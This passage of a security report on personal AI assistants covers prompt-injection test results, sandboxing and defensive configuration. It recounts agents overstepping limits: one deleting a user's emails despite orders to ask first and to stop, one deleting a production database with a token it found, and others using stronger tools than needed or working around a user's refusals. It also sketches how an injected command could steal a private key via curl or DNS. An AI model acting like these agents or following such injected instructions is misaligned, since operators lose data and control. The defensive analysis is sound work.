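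According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic also recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The result is remarkable, but it applies to Anthropic's own software. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

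Injection success rates against OpenAI's models depend heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against its own models and used the resulting attacks to harden later releases. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The same model did far worse on Gray Swan's benchmark. The extra attempts don't explain the gap, because with a 0.05% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts is less than 1%. More likely explanations are that the attacks were indirect and that OpenAI had not trained the model against them.

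Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a similar gap for a newer model. By OpenAI's own measurement in October 2026, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injections are the main risk for an assistant that reads strangers' email.

Companies' own reports are hard to compare. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the reports of four companies. Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of task and for repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, on known attacks, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Meta used AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks.

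Outside tests have reported worse results. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, contrasts a commissioned test of Anthropic's Claude Code that recorded no successful injections with a later test in which a researcher succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. PromptArmor, an AI security company, claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, has higher attack success rates against leading models than any other benchmark and the only known success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor benefits from alarming results, much as model developers benefit from reassuring ones.

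The evidence indicates that newer models resist attacks better than the models in GrantBox did, at least the attacks that developers test. It doesn't give operators a single number they could apply to an assistant with a shell, a browser and an inbox.

### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

An attacker who can send one email can send a hundred, so a low success rate per attempt offers less comfort than it seems to. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

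1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a success rate of *p* = 1% per attempt and *n* = 100 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and that chance first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt. To keep the total risk from 100 attempts below 5%, an operator would need to hold the attacker's success rate to about 0.05% per attempt.

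A rate near 1% is realistic. Anthropic reported 1.4% for its Opus 4.5 browser agent with improved safeguards, against an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts in each test environment. *n* counts only the hostile attempts that the assistant reads, so harmless mail doesn't add to this risk. But the attacker chooses *n* and can send more emails at almost no cost.

Several published results include success rates for both one attempt and many, so we can use them to check the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen without safeguards. Schneier on Security quotes the other figures. The last column shows the formula's result when *p* is the rate for one attempt.

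| Model | One attempt | Measured after several | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

In every case, the measured risk rises with repetition, but more slowly than the formula implies. This is probably because *p* is an average over situations of very different difficulty. If half of all situations were immune and attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the other half, the average would still be 1%. But after 100 attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in only 43% of situations, because repetition achieves nothing in the immune half. This helps the operator only if the attacker can't tell the situations apart, since an attacker who concentrates on the vulnerable half would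 succeed in 87% of those situations after 100 attempts.

The success of attacks also depends heavily on the task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Attackers given 200 attempts at the screen-control version succeeded 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on.

Independence also fails when the attacker learns from refusals, and then the formula can understate the risk. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 commercial models in which attackers could continue the conversation after a refusal. Their success rate rose from about 18% to 73% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from a few percent to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, but fell against Amazon's Nova models. Cisco's attackers spoke to the models directly, whereas somebody who plants a document often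 can't see how the assistant responds, though sometimes they can. The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested posted detailed public replies even when an injection failed, so an attacker could practise on a project of their own before attacking a more valuable one.

Attempts can also be too similar to count separately. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful test attacks may contain one attack repeated many times. Sending that attack a thousand times gains the attacker little if the model reliably resists it. An attack that succeeds against a model may work against many operators who use that model, so their risks are not independent either.

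### OpenClaw's replies

OpenClaw's developers don't claim that pairing and allowlists solve this problem. They say in their guidance that injection can happen even if only the operator can message the assistant, because "the sender is not the only threat surface". They offer several ways to reduce the risk.

They advise operators to use the strongest recent model for any assistant that has tools, and warn against small or old models for untrusted inboxes. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In its tests of OpenClaw with six models and 47 attack scenarios, OpenClaw withstood between 17% and 83% of attacks, depending on the model. The scenarios include openly malicious requests as well as hidden ones, so the range doesn't measure resistance to injection alone.

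GrantBox found that GPT-5 was easier to hijack than DeepSeek-V3 in ReAct mode. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model that follows complex instructions well will also follow an attacker's. In planning mode, however, DeepSeek-V3 was easier to hijack. General ability is therefore a poor guide to how well a model resists injection, and an operator would do better to compare models on injection tests, where Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed tenfold.

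OpenClaw's stricter context settings can keep a stranger's quoted post away from the model, but they have no effect on web pages, emails or attachments that the assistant opens with its own tools.

For those, the developers suggest a separate reader agent, with no tools or only read-only ones, that summarises untrusted content for the main assistant. In the invoice request, the reader would open each PDF and report the supplier and the amount. A hidden instruction to email the server keys would reach a model that can't send email. The attacker might still influence the summary, and the main assistant would act on it with the operator's full rights, so the benefit depends on how much text the reader is allowed to pass on.

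OpenClaw also places markers around outside content to label it as untrusted, but the model may still follow instructions inside them. The developers describe instructions in the system prompt as "soft guidance only" and reserve the term "hard enforcement" for tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and channel allowlists. A channel allowlist does not block malicious instructions in a PDF in the downloads folder, and by default, host commands run without an approval prompt or a sandbox.

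## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

Even when the downloads folder contains no hostile PDF and the request really comes from the operator, the assistant can still delete the wrong folder or send the invoices to the wrong accountant. Neither sender checks nor better resistance to injection can prevent these mistakes, because the sender is genuine and nothing has been injected.

### An inbox and a production database

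In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had tried it on a test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it because it worked well. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had told the assistant to ask before taking any action. It began deleting messages in bulk anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop by instant message. That didn't work, and she had to run to the Mac mini to stop it. It is unclear whether she got the emails back.

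Yue was a legitimate user giving a legitimate order. The assistant had permission to delete her mail, and her instruction to ask first was only text in the model's input. Her orders to stop were also messages, so the channel that let her control the assistant from anywhere didn't let her stop it in an emergency.

In April 2026, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost the live production database its customers relied on. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, found mismatched credentials during a routine task. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups.

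Nobody had deliberately given the agent permission to delete PocketOS's database and backups. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent searched local files for a way to gain access and found a token. PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed deletions, and Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of customer data, but The Verge reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. The Verge also advises caution about the details because some come from the chatbot's own explanation. A model's explanation of its mistake is generated text and may not match what happened.

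### What 290 reports show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) looks for patterns in 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. The paper excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

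Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it hurt anyone. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. One report can have several causes, so the figures below add up to more than 290.

| Where the cause lay | Cause | Reports |
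|---|---|---|
| Model | It took a wrong action | 130 |
| Model | It did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| Model | It followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
| Surrounding software | A guardrail failed | 147 |
| Surrounding software | A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| User | Automatic approval was on | 80 |
| User | The approval prompt did not show what the command would do | 31 |

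Some of the wrong actions were simple errors. A user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a project's cache, and it erased the D: drive. The agent's command could reach the whole drive, although the job concerned one project. A second report attributes the erasure of a D: drive to the way Antigravity handled quotation marks in a file path. Other agents misjudged the scope of the job. One deleted all the project's code when it was supposed to delete only the files it had created.

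Instructions failed in two ways. In 38 reports, the instruction was in the model's input and the model ignored it. In 28, the instruction was missing because the software had dropped it while shortening a long conversation to make it fit. A better model may follow more of the instructions it receives, but that doesn't help when the software has removed one.

User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Six reports involved both problems. OpenClaw also lets its agent act without asking by default.

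Zhong and colleagues also found that in 42% of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the report made the outcome clear, the user could not fully recover in 40% of cases, recovered with considerable effort in 29%, and recovered easily in 31%. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

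An operator can't estimate how likely an accident is from these reports, because people post when they have lost something, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each report. The 80 cases with automatic approval aren't evidence that it makes accidents more likely, because the study has no figure for how many users switch it on. The 40% may also be too high, since people who restore a file in a minute have less reason to complain.

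The sample also favours damage that people notice. A missing folder is obvious, but a thief can copy a key without removing it, so the count for injected instructions may be low partly because some victims never found out. The set also includes a few reports of the opposite problem, in which Claude Code kept asking for approval after the user had told it to stop asking. Nearly all the evidence comes from programmers, who keep more of their work under version control than most people who might want an assistant to tidy their files.

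### Staying in the folder and exceeding the task

Agents can also do more than they were asked to while staying within their permissions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed other projects too. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's README, its introductory document, without being asked.

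A third interviewee was debugging with OpenAI's Codex and refused several of its requests. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. This is hard to judge even in principle. An agent that is refused access to a password file does well to find another way to finish, unless it does so by getting the same password from somewhere else, which ignores the point of the refusal.

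These are a few people's recollections, and the survey didn't measure how common such experiences are. The researchers had drafted a question about unexpected behaviour but dropped it after a trial because the fixed answers felt too restrictive. Of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions, 81% said they were more willing to grant access with a clearly bounded scope, and 56% said they would never grant root or sudo access, which a root-equivalent assistant has from the start.

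Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended. A folder permission can't limit an agent to the changes a job requires. Narrowing the permission to one project would have protected the first interviewee's other work, but not the second interviewee's README.

### Using a stronger tool than the job needs

An agent can do exactly what the user asked and still use more authority than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures this. Each of its 544 simulated tasks can be completed with any of six tools. Three are standard, and three have broader powers or bypass safeguards. To change an employee's manager, for instance, an agent can use the normal HR system, which checks and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database.

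The benchmark counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool while a standard one remains untried. It also makes the standard tools fail with temporary errors, such as a service being down for maintenance, to see how agents respond. These errors have nothing to do with permissions, so they give the agent no reason to use a stronger tool.

Six of the eleven models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of tasks. The small open models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 65% and 56%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made these choices more common. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

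The measure misses some unnecessary escalation. Once an agent has tried all three standard tools, using a stronger one no longer counts against it, even though calling any of the three again would have worked. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports how many tasks agents completed without ever using a stronger tool.

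In benchmark tests on eight models, adding a note to each tool's description stating its level of privilege cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant notes in the same format had no such effect. On most models, though, the privilege notes mainly delayed escalation until the agent had tried the standard tools. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a stronger tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

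Training models to use fewer privileges has had modest effects in at least one test. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports over-privileged choices in 45.0% of ToolPrivBench tasks for a model with this training and 45.2% for the same model without it. Adding an instruction about privilege lowered the rates to 37.9% and 41.2%, respectively.

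The tasks are simulations, and they always offer a powerful tool the task doesn't require. But host execution does too, because a shell gives access to every command the account can run. An operator can prevent the model from using the stronger tool by not supplying it, however the model behaves after an error.

### Preventing damage and undoing it

Confinement prevents accidents that reach beyond what the task needs. If Antigravity's commands had been able to write only to the project folder, clearing the cache could not have erased the drive. PocketOS's agent could not have deleted the volume if it had been unable to read the file containing the token or connect to Railway.

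Confinement gives much less protection when the assistant damages what it was asked to work on. One report that Zhong and colleagues collected involves Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks, and 110 sensitive legal documents in iCloud. iCloud can leave an empty placeholder on the computer while a file's contents stay online. Cowork copied the placeholders, then deleted the originals. Reorganising files ordinarily involves copying and deleting, so a sandbox that lets an assistant tidy a folder would normally allow both.

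When nobody is attacking, it matters whether the operator can undo the assistant's action. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses two questions to rank actions that a task doesn't need: can somebody reverse the action, and does it affect anyone else?

| Unneeded action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user | 1 |
| Reversible, affects a third party | 3 |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | 9 |
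| Irreversible, affects a third party or money | 27 |

The weights are the researchers' judgement and don't measure actual losses, but they are still useful for choosing tools. Permanently deleting an invoice would score 9, while moving it to a trash folder would score 1. An inbox assistant that could archive messages but not delete them could still have archived messages Yue wanted in her inbox, but she could have restored them.

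Backups help only if the assistant can't destroy them too, and PocketOS's backups were in the volume that the agent deleted. Programmers often rely on Git, which records successive versions of a project, but it keeps this history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. Git also doesn't cover files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore. Some file systems can take snapshots, which preserve files as they were at a given moment. Snapshots cover more files, but restoring a whole disk from one may discard work the user has done since.

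Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that handles these problems more precisely. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the original files alone until the user accepts the changes, which the agent can't do itself. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it restore an earlier state.

A test of YoloFS gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deletes source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it mistook the changes for normal behaviour, such as when an installation script overwrote the project's settings, but the user could still reject them. On 112 simple file operations, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the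 time with YoloFS and 98% without it.

The researchers designed the 11 tasks themselves. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out. In a large project, a user might accept a long list of changes as carelessly as others accept prompts. YoloFS also runs only on Linux and covers only local files.

No file system can take back a secret that an assistant has already sent to a stranger, or restore a database at a cloud provider. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before an agent reads sensitive files. For actions on other systems, the service has to provide a way to undo them. Railway has since added a delay before deletions, according to Particle.news. For the invoice request, the operator could let the assistant save emails only as drafts. The operator could then catch a wrong address before any harm was done, but would have to open the drafts and send them.

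## How does a sandbox confine an assistant's tools?

A sandbox can stop a command from leaking a private key because programs can open files and network connections only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. They do this by making requests known as system calls, which the kernel can refuse.

### One command, from the key to the network

Suppose the hidden instruction in the PDF works, and the model requests a shell command that joins two programs. The first, "cat", reads the private key that the operator uses to log in to servers. The second, "curl", uploads the key to the attacker's server.

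The kernel has to start both programs before they can run, so a policy can forbid it from starting them, or the sandbox can leave them out. Neither measure helps much on its own, because a script in almost any programming language can also read a file and upload it. The default container image described in OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* includes both curl and Python.

"cat" then makes a system call to open the key file. The kernel checks whether the account running "cat" may read the file. Private keys are normally readable only by their owner, so the call fails if the assistant runs under a different account. A sandbox policy can block the call even if the assistant runs under the owner's account. A container has its own file system, which normally doesn't contain the key, so "cat" reports that the file doesn't exist.

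The sandbox has to refuse access when a program tries to open a file, because the kernel checks the file's ordinary permissions then and not at each later read. If the permissions are tightened afterwards, a program that already has the file open can still use it.

Once "cat" has read the key, "curl" looks up the numeric address of the attacker's server in the domain name system (DNS), and this lookup alone can leak the key. An attacker who runs the name server for a domain can have the command encode pieces of the key as names within that domain and look them up one by one. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends limiting lookups to designated servers. Those servers also have to refuse unknown domains, or they would forward the queries to the attacker's name server.

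"curl" next makes system calls to create a connection and contact the server. A policy can refuse either call, and a container without a network has no route to the outside. Some sandboxes allow part of the traffic and send it through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. Docker's own agent sandboxes work this way.

The key can also leak without "curl". If "cat" prints it, the runtime adds the output to the model's input, which often goes to another company's server. The model could then put the key into a chat message. OpenClaw keeps its gateway on the host even when it sandboxes the tools, so the messaging connections still work when the container has no network. Blocking the container's network therefore only stops commands in the container from sending the key out directly, while blocking the read prevents all of these leaks.

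### Mechanisms and what they share with the host

The simplest mechanism is a separate user account for the assistant. This keeps the assistant out of the operator's private files, but it can still read any file that all accounts may read. The account also shares the kernel and the network connection, and its network access is unrestricted unless the operator adds firewall rules for it. Adding the account to the "docker" group or giving it sudo rights would undo most of the protection.

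Operating-system policies can restrict a program further without changing its account. On Linux, Landlock lets a program permanently give up access to files, and on newer kernels to network ports, for itself and everything it starts. Seccomp filters system calls by type and simple arguments. It can block every attempt to create a network connection, but it can't block access to a specific file, such as a private key, because it can't read the file name. Sandboxes therefore often combine it with a mechanism that controls file access. On macOS, Seatbelt covers both files and the network in one policy.

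Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the operating system enforces the limits on every shell command and on any programs the command starts, called child processes. Covering child processes is the main advantage over a check inside the assistant. NVIDIA explains that an application can inspect a command before it starts but loses control once another program takes over, so an attacker can call a forbidden tool through a permitted one.

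A sandbox helps only if it starts. According to Anthropic, if a required program is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, though users can make it fail with an error instead. Users can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox.

Kernel features called namespaces give each container a separate view of files, processes and network connections. All containers use the host's kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw may be able to break out. OpenClaw's *Docker backend* describes several defaults that make this harder. The container's own system files are read-only, its programs can't gain new privileges, and it gives up all Linux "capabilities", which are portions of root's power and are unrelated to the capability tokens that Hardy proposed.

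gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts an intermediary kernel between the program and the host. This is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker would usually have to defeat gVisor before reaching a flaw in the host's kernel. In return, programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some don't work at all.

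A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control only of the virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a folder shared with it or a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, can start a microVM in roughly an eighth of a second. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but doesn't list it as a mandatory control.

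OpenClaw can run tools over SSH on a remote machine, which shares neither a kernel nor a disk with the host. It copies the workspace, the folder where the agent keeps its files, to the remote machine once and doesn't copy changes back automatically, so if the assistant tidied a folder there, the operator's own copy wouldn't change. The separation is lost if the SSH target is the host itself. OpenClaw's sample configuration uses "gateway-host" as its target, and an operator who took this literally would get only the protection of whichever account the assistant logs in to.

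The start-up costs below are typical magnitudes, which vary with the hardware and the software installed.

| Mechanism | Shares the host's kernel? | Start-up cost | Typical weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Yes | None after setup | Shared files, sudo or Docker rights, open network |
| Landlock, seccomp, Seatbelt | Yes | Milliseconds | Gaps in the policy, exempted commands |
| Container | Yes | Up to a few seconds | Kernel flaws, broad mounts |
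| gVisor | Yes, but with far less direct contact | Similar to a container | Flaws in gVisor, broad mounts |
| Small virtual machine | No | A fraction of a second to several seconds | Shared folders, flaws in the simulated hardware |
| Remote machine | No | Seconds to minutes for a new machine | Credentials and network access on that machine |

### Settings that matter under every mechanism

A virtual machine that can read the operator's whole home folder protects the private key less well than an ordinary container that can read only the downloads. The attack in the example does not require a kernel flaw if the key is inside the sandbox and the network is open.

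A sandbox's mounts, the host folders that the operator makes available inside it, determine which host files its tools can reach. In one version of Claude Desktop, code runs in a virtual machine, but the agent can read, create and change files anywhere in the folders the user attaches. Administrators can restrict this access by limiting which folders users may attach, according to Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access*.

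OpenClaw uses mounts, which apply to every program in the container, rather than a list of permitted paths inside the gateway. OpenClaw's *Multiple folders for one agent* explains that such a list wouldn't be complete, because a permitted shell can bypass it when opening files.

OpenClaw refuses to mount some locations, including system folders and folders that commonly hold credentials, such as .ssh. It also blocks the folders that hold the Docker socket, the file through which programs send commands to the Docker daemon. A container that can use the socket effectively controls the host, for the same reason that members of the "docker" group do.

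Each mount is either read-only or writable. A read-only mount prevents the assistant from altering or deleting files, but it doesn't keep them secret. Mounts are writable by default, according to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, so an operator who wants to share reference documents without risking changes to them has to make the mount read-only.

Outgoing network access, or egress, affects how easily stolen data can leave. OpenClaw's Docker containers have no network access by default. This is simple and strict, but it prevents the assistant from installing software or fetching web pages from inside the container. An allowlist is more practical for many jobs. NemoClaw, a set of restrictions that NVIDIA offers for OpenClaw, permits several destinations by default, including GitHub, Telegram and the npm software registry. It intercepts other connections so the operator can approve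 or reject them, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?*.

An attacker can also have an account on a permitted service. A rule that checks only the destination's name can't distinguish an upload to the operator's GitHub project from an upload to the attacker's. The operator would need a rule that also checks the account or project, or would have to stop permitting the service.

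Every command in a sandbox can access the credentials there. OpenClaw's sandboxed commands don't inherit the gateway's environment variables, which are named values often used to give programs passwords and keys. Operators can add specific variables for tools that need them, but anyone with access to the Docker daemon can then read their values in the container's settings.

NVIDIA recommends injecting secrets instead. In one common form, the sandboxed program sends a request without the credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds it. An attacker then can't copy the credential but may still be able to use it through the proxy. PocketOS's agent could have deleted the storage volume through such a proxy without seeing the credential, so the operator also has to restrict what the credential permits.

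The final setting is the sandbox's lifetime. If the assistant reuses one container for months, source code and secrets from old jobs accumulate in it, and an attacker who hijacks a single session can reach them all. NVIDIA therefore recommends controls on the sandbox's lifetime. Replacing the container also removes any malicious program an attacker left in it, but doesn't clean the mounted folders. A script planted in a writable workspace will still be there when the next container mounts it.

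### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, has ranked these protections for coding agents. It bases the ranking on its experience and gives no counts of attacks. It considers three controls mandatory.

The first control blocks outgoing network connections except to approved destinations. This prevents a hijacked agent from uploading keys or source code. It also blocks a reverse shell, in which a program on the victim's machine connects to the attacker and accepts further commands. Without this control, one successful injection can give the attacker a continuing session on the machine.

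The second control blocks writing outside the workspace. Many programs read settings files in the home folder, and some of these files contain commands. For example, a shell runs its start-up file whenever a terminal opens. If a sandboxed command could add a line to that file, the line would run later, outside the sandbox and with the operator's rights. An attacker could also change the address Git sends data to, or put a fake copy of Python where the operator's shell will find it first.

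The third control stops the agent from changing its own configuration files, even inside the workspace. These files may contain standing instructions or hooks, which are commands that run automatically on certain events. Hooks often run outside the sandbox. If a hijacked agent adds a hook to a shared project, the hook can also affect everyone who later downloads the project. NVIDIA would let users approve some other writes outside the workspace, but users would have to edit configuration files themselves.

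OpenClaw illustrates why the operating system should enforce this rule. The assistant has a tool for changing the gateway's settings, and according to OpenClaw, the tool blocks changes that would loosen the rules for running commands. With host execution, however, a shell command can normally edit the settings file directly, just as it can edit the list of approved senders.

NVIDIA lists blocking the agent from reading files outside the workspace as a recommended control, not a mandatory one. In the example, the three mandatory controls would block the upload by "curl", but "cat" could still read the key and print it into the model's input. A coding agent may then have no easy way to send the key elsewhere. A personal assistant with email and chat tools could send it through those, so its operator should treat the restriction on reading as mandatory too.

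NVIDIA suggests applying the controls in tiers. An organisation first blocks access to its most sensitive files in a way that users can't override. The agent may read and write freely in its workspace, apart from configuration files, and may perform a few listed operations elsewhere, such as reading only the GitLab key from the .ssh folder. A person approves or rejects any other action case by case.

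### When OpenClaw uses its sandbox

OpenClaw's developers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" but say it materially limits access to files and processes. The operator has to turn it on. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* describes three modes:

- With "off", commands run on the host.
- With "non-main", the agent's main session runs on the host and all other sessions run in a sandbox.
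- With "all", every session runs in a sandbox.

The "non-main" mode sandboxes group chats, which always count as other sessions. A separate setting determines whether direct messages all go to the main session or each have their own, so a friend's approved message might be handled in a sandbox on one installation and on the host on another. Sandboxing in this mode also doesn't depend on what the assistant reads. If the operator uses the main session to ask for the invoices, the assistant opens the hostile PDF on the host.

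Operators can also configure a sandbox without turning it on, for example by filling in the Docker settings but leaving the mode at "off". OpenClaw's security audit checks for this mistake. The command "openclaw sandbox explain" prints the settings that apply to a session and whether the session is in a sandbox.

A second setting, scope, determines which sessions share a container. By default, each agent has one container for all its sandboxed sessions. The operator can instead give every session its own container or use a single one for all agents. If Anna and Ben use the same agent in separate sessions, a command from Ben's session can by default read files that Anna's session left in their shared container.

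When an OpenClaw installation has guests, the operator can require a sandbox for everyone in a particular role. Each guest with a gateway profile then gets a separate environment and workspace, whatever the scope. Guests can't switch the sandbox off or move a command to the host. If the sandbox can't start, their commands don't run, whereas Claude Code continues without one by default.

The third setting controls the tools' access to the agent's workspace. The default in OpenClaw's *Workspace access* is "none", which hides the workspace and gives the tools a private folder to write in. With "ro" the tools can read the workspace but not change it, and with "rw" they can do both. Files that people send in a chat go into the sandbox under every setting, so the assistant can still open an attached invoice.

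These limits depend partly on where the sandbox runs. In a local container, they apply to shell commands as well as OpenClaw's file tools. On a remote machine, the shell follows that machine's permissions, and "ro" alone doesn't prevent a command from changing files.

### Removing a tool, sandboxing it, or running it on the host

An operator has three choices for each powerful tool. They can remove it through OpenClaw's tool policy, so the model can't call it. They can run it in the sandbox, which limits what it can reach. Or they can let it run on the host with the rights of the gateway's account.

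Removing a tool gives the strongest guarantee against its misuse, because the assistant can no longer call it. A denial always overrides a permission, and if the operator has listed permitted tools, OpenClaw blocks all others. But the policy only checks tool names. An operator who wants a read-only assistant might deny "write" and "edit" but keep "exec", which runs shell commands. As OpenClaw's *Exec tool* warns, those commands can still delete or overwrite files. To make the assistant read-only, the operator also has to remove "exec" or confine it to a sandbox where all files are read-only.

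The tool policy also covers tools that act outside the container, such as an email tool that can send messages through a separate server. In a sandboxed session, these added tools must be on a second list that applies only to sandboxes. Sometimes a mail tool disappears after operators turn sandboxing on, and they usually restore it by adding it to this list. Data can then leave through the tool again, even if the container has no network access.

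OpenClaw has an elevated mode that lets shell commands, but no other tools, run outside the sandbox. An authorised user can switch it on for a session, and the model can also request it for a single command. The operator decides whether the mode is available and which senders may use it. Elevated mode can't restore a tool that the policy has removed.

Like the channel allowlist, this list of senders offers little protection against injection. If the operator is allowed to use elevated mode, malicious instructions in a PDF can make the model run the attacker's command on the host, by default without an approval prompt. An operator who relies on the sandbox should therefore disable elevated mode and change the configuration by hand when a job needs the host.

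### The same request under two configurations

OpenClaw's documentation includes examples near both extremes. One is a personal agent with full access and the sandbox off. The other runs every session in its own Docker container, with no network and a read-only workspace. Suppose this second configuration also disables elevated mode and removes the messaging tool. Suppose too that the operator sends the usual request to tidy the downloads and email the invoices, and the hostile PDF is among the files.

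| Attempted step | Loose configuration | Locked configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Start the attacker's command | It runs on the host without a prompt. | It runs in the container. |
| Read the private key | The operator's account may read it. | The container has no such file. |
| Upload the key | The host's network carries it. | The container has no network. |
| Send the key in a chat message | The messaging tool can send it. | The model has neither the key nor the tool. |
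| Add a command to the shell's start-up file | The host runs it when the operator next opens a terminal. | The command can't reach the host's file. |
| Repeat the command on the host | It is already running there. | OpenClaw refuses elevated mode. |

The locked column shows what would happen if the model followed the attacker's instruction completely. In practice, the assistant couldn't open the PDF, because the container has no access to the downloads folder. It also couldn't sort the files or send an email. The operator could attach the invoices to a chat message one at a time for the assistant to read, but that would save hardly any work.

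A useful configuration needs a few exceptions. For example, the operator can mount the downloads folder as writable and leave out the rest of the home folder. Because the downloads folder is outside the agent's workspace, OpenClaw requires the setting "dangerouslyAllowExternalBindSources". This is less dangerous here than the name suggests, because OpenClaw still blocks the credential and system folders.

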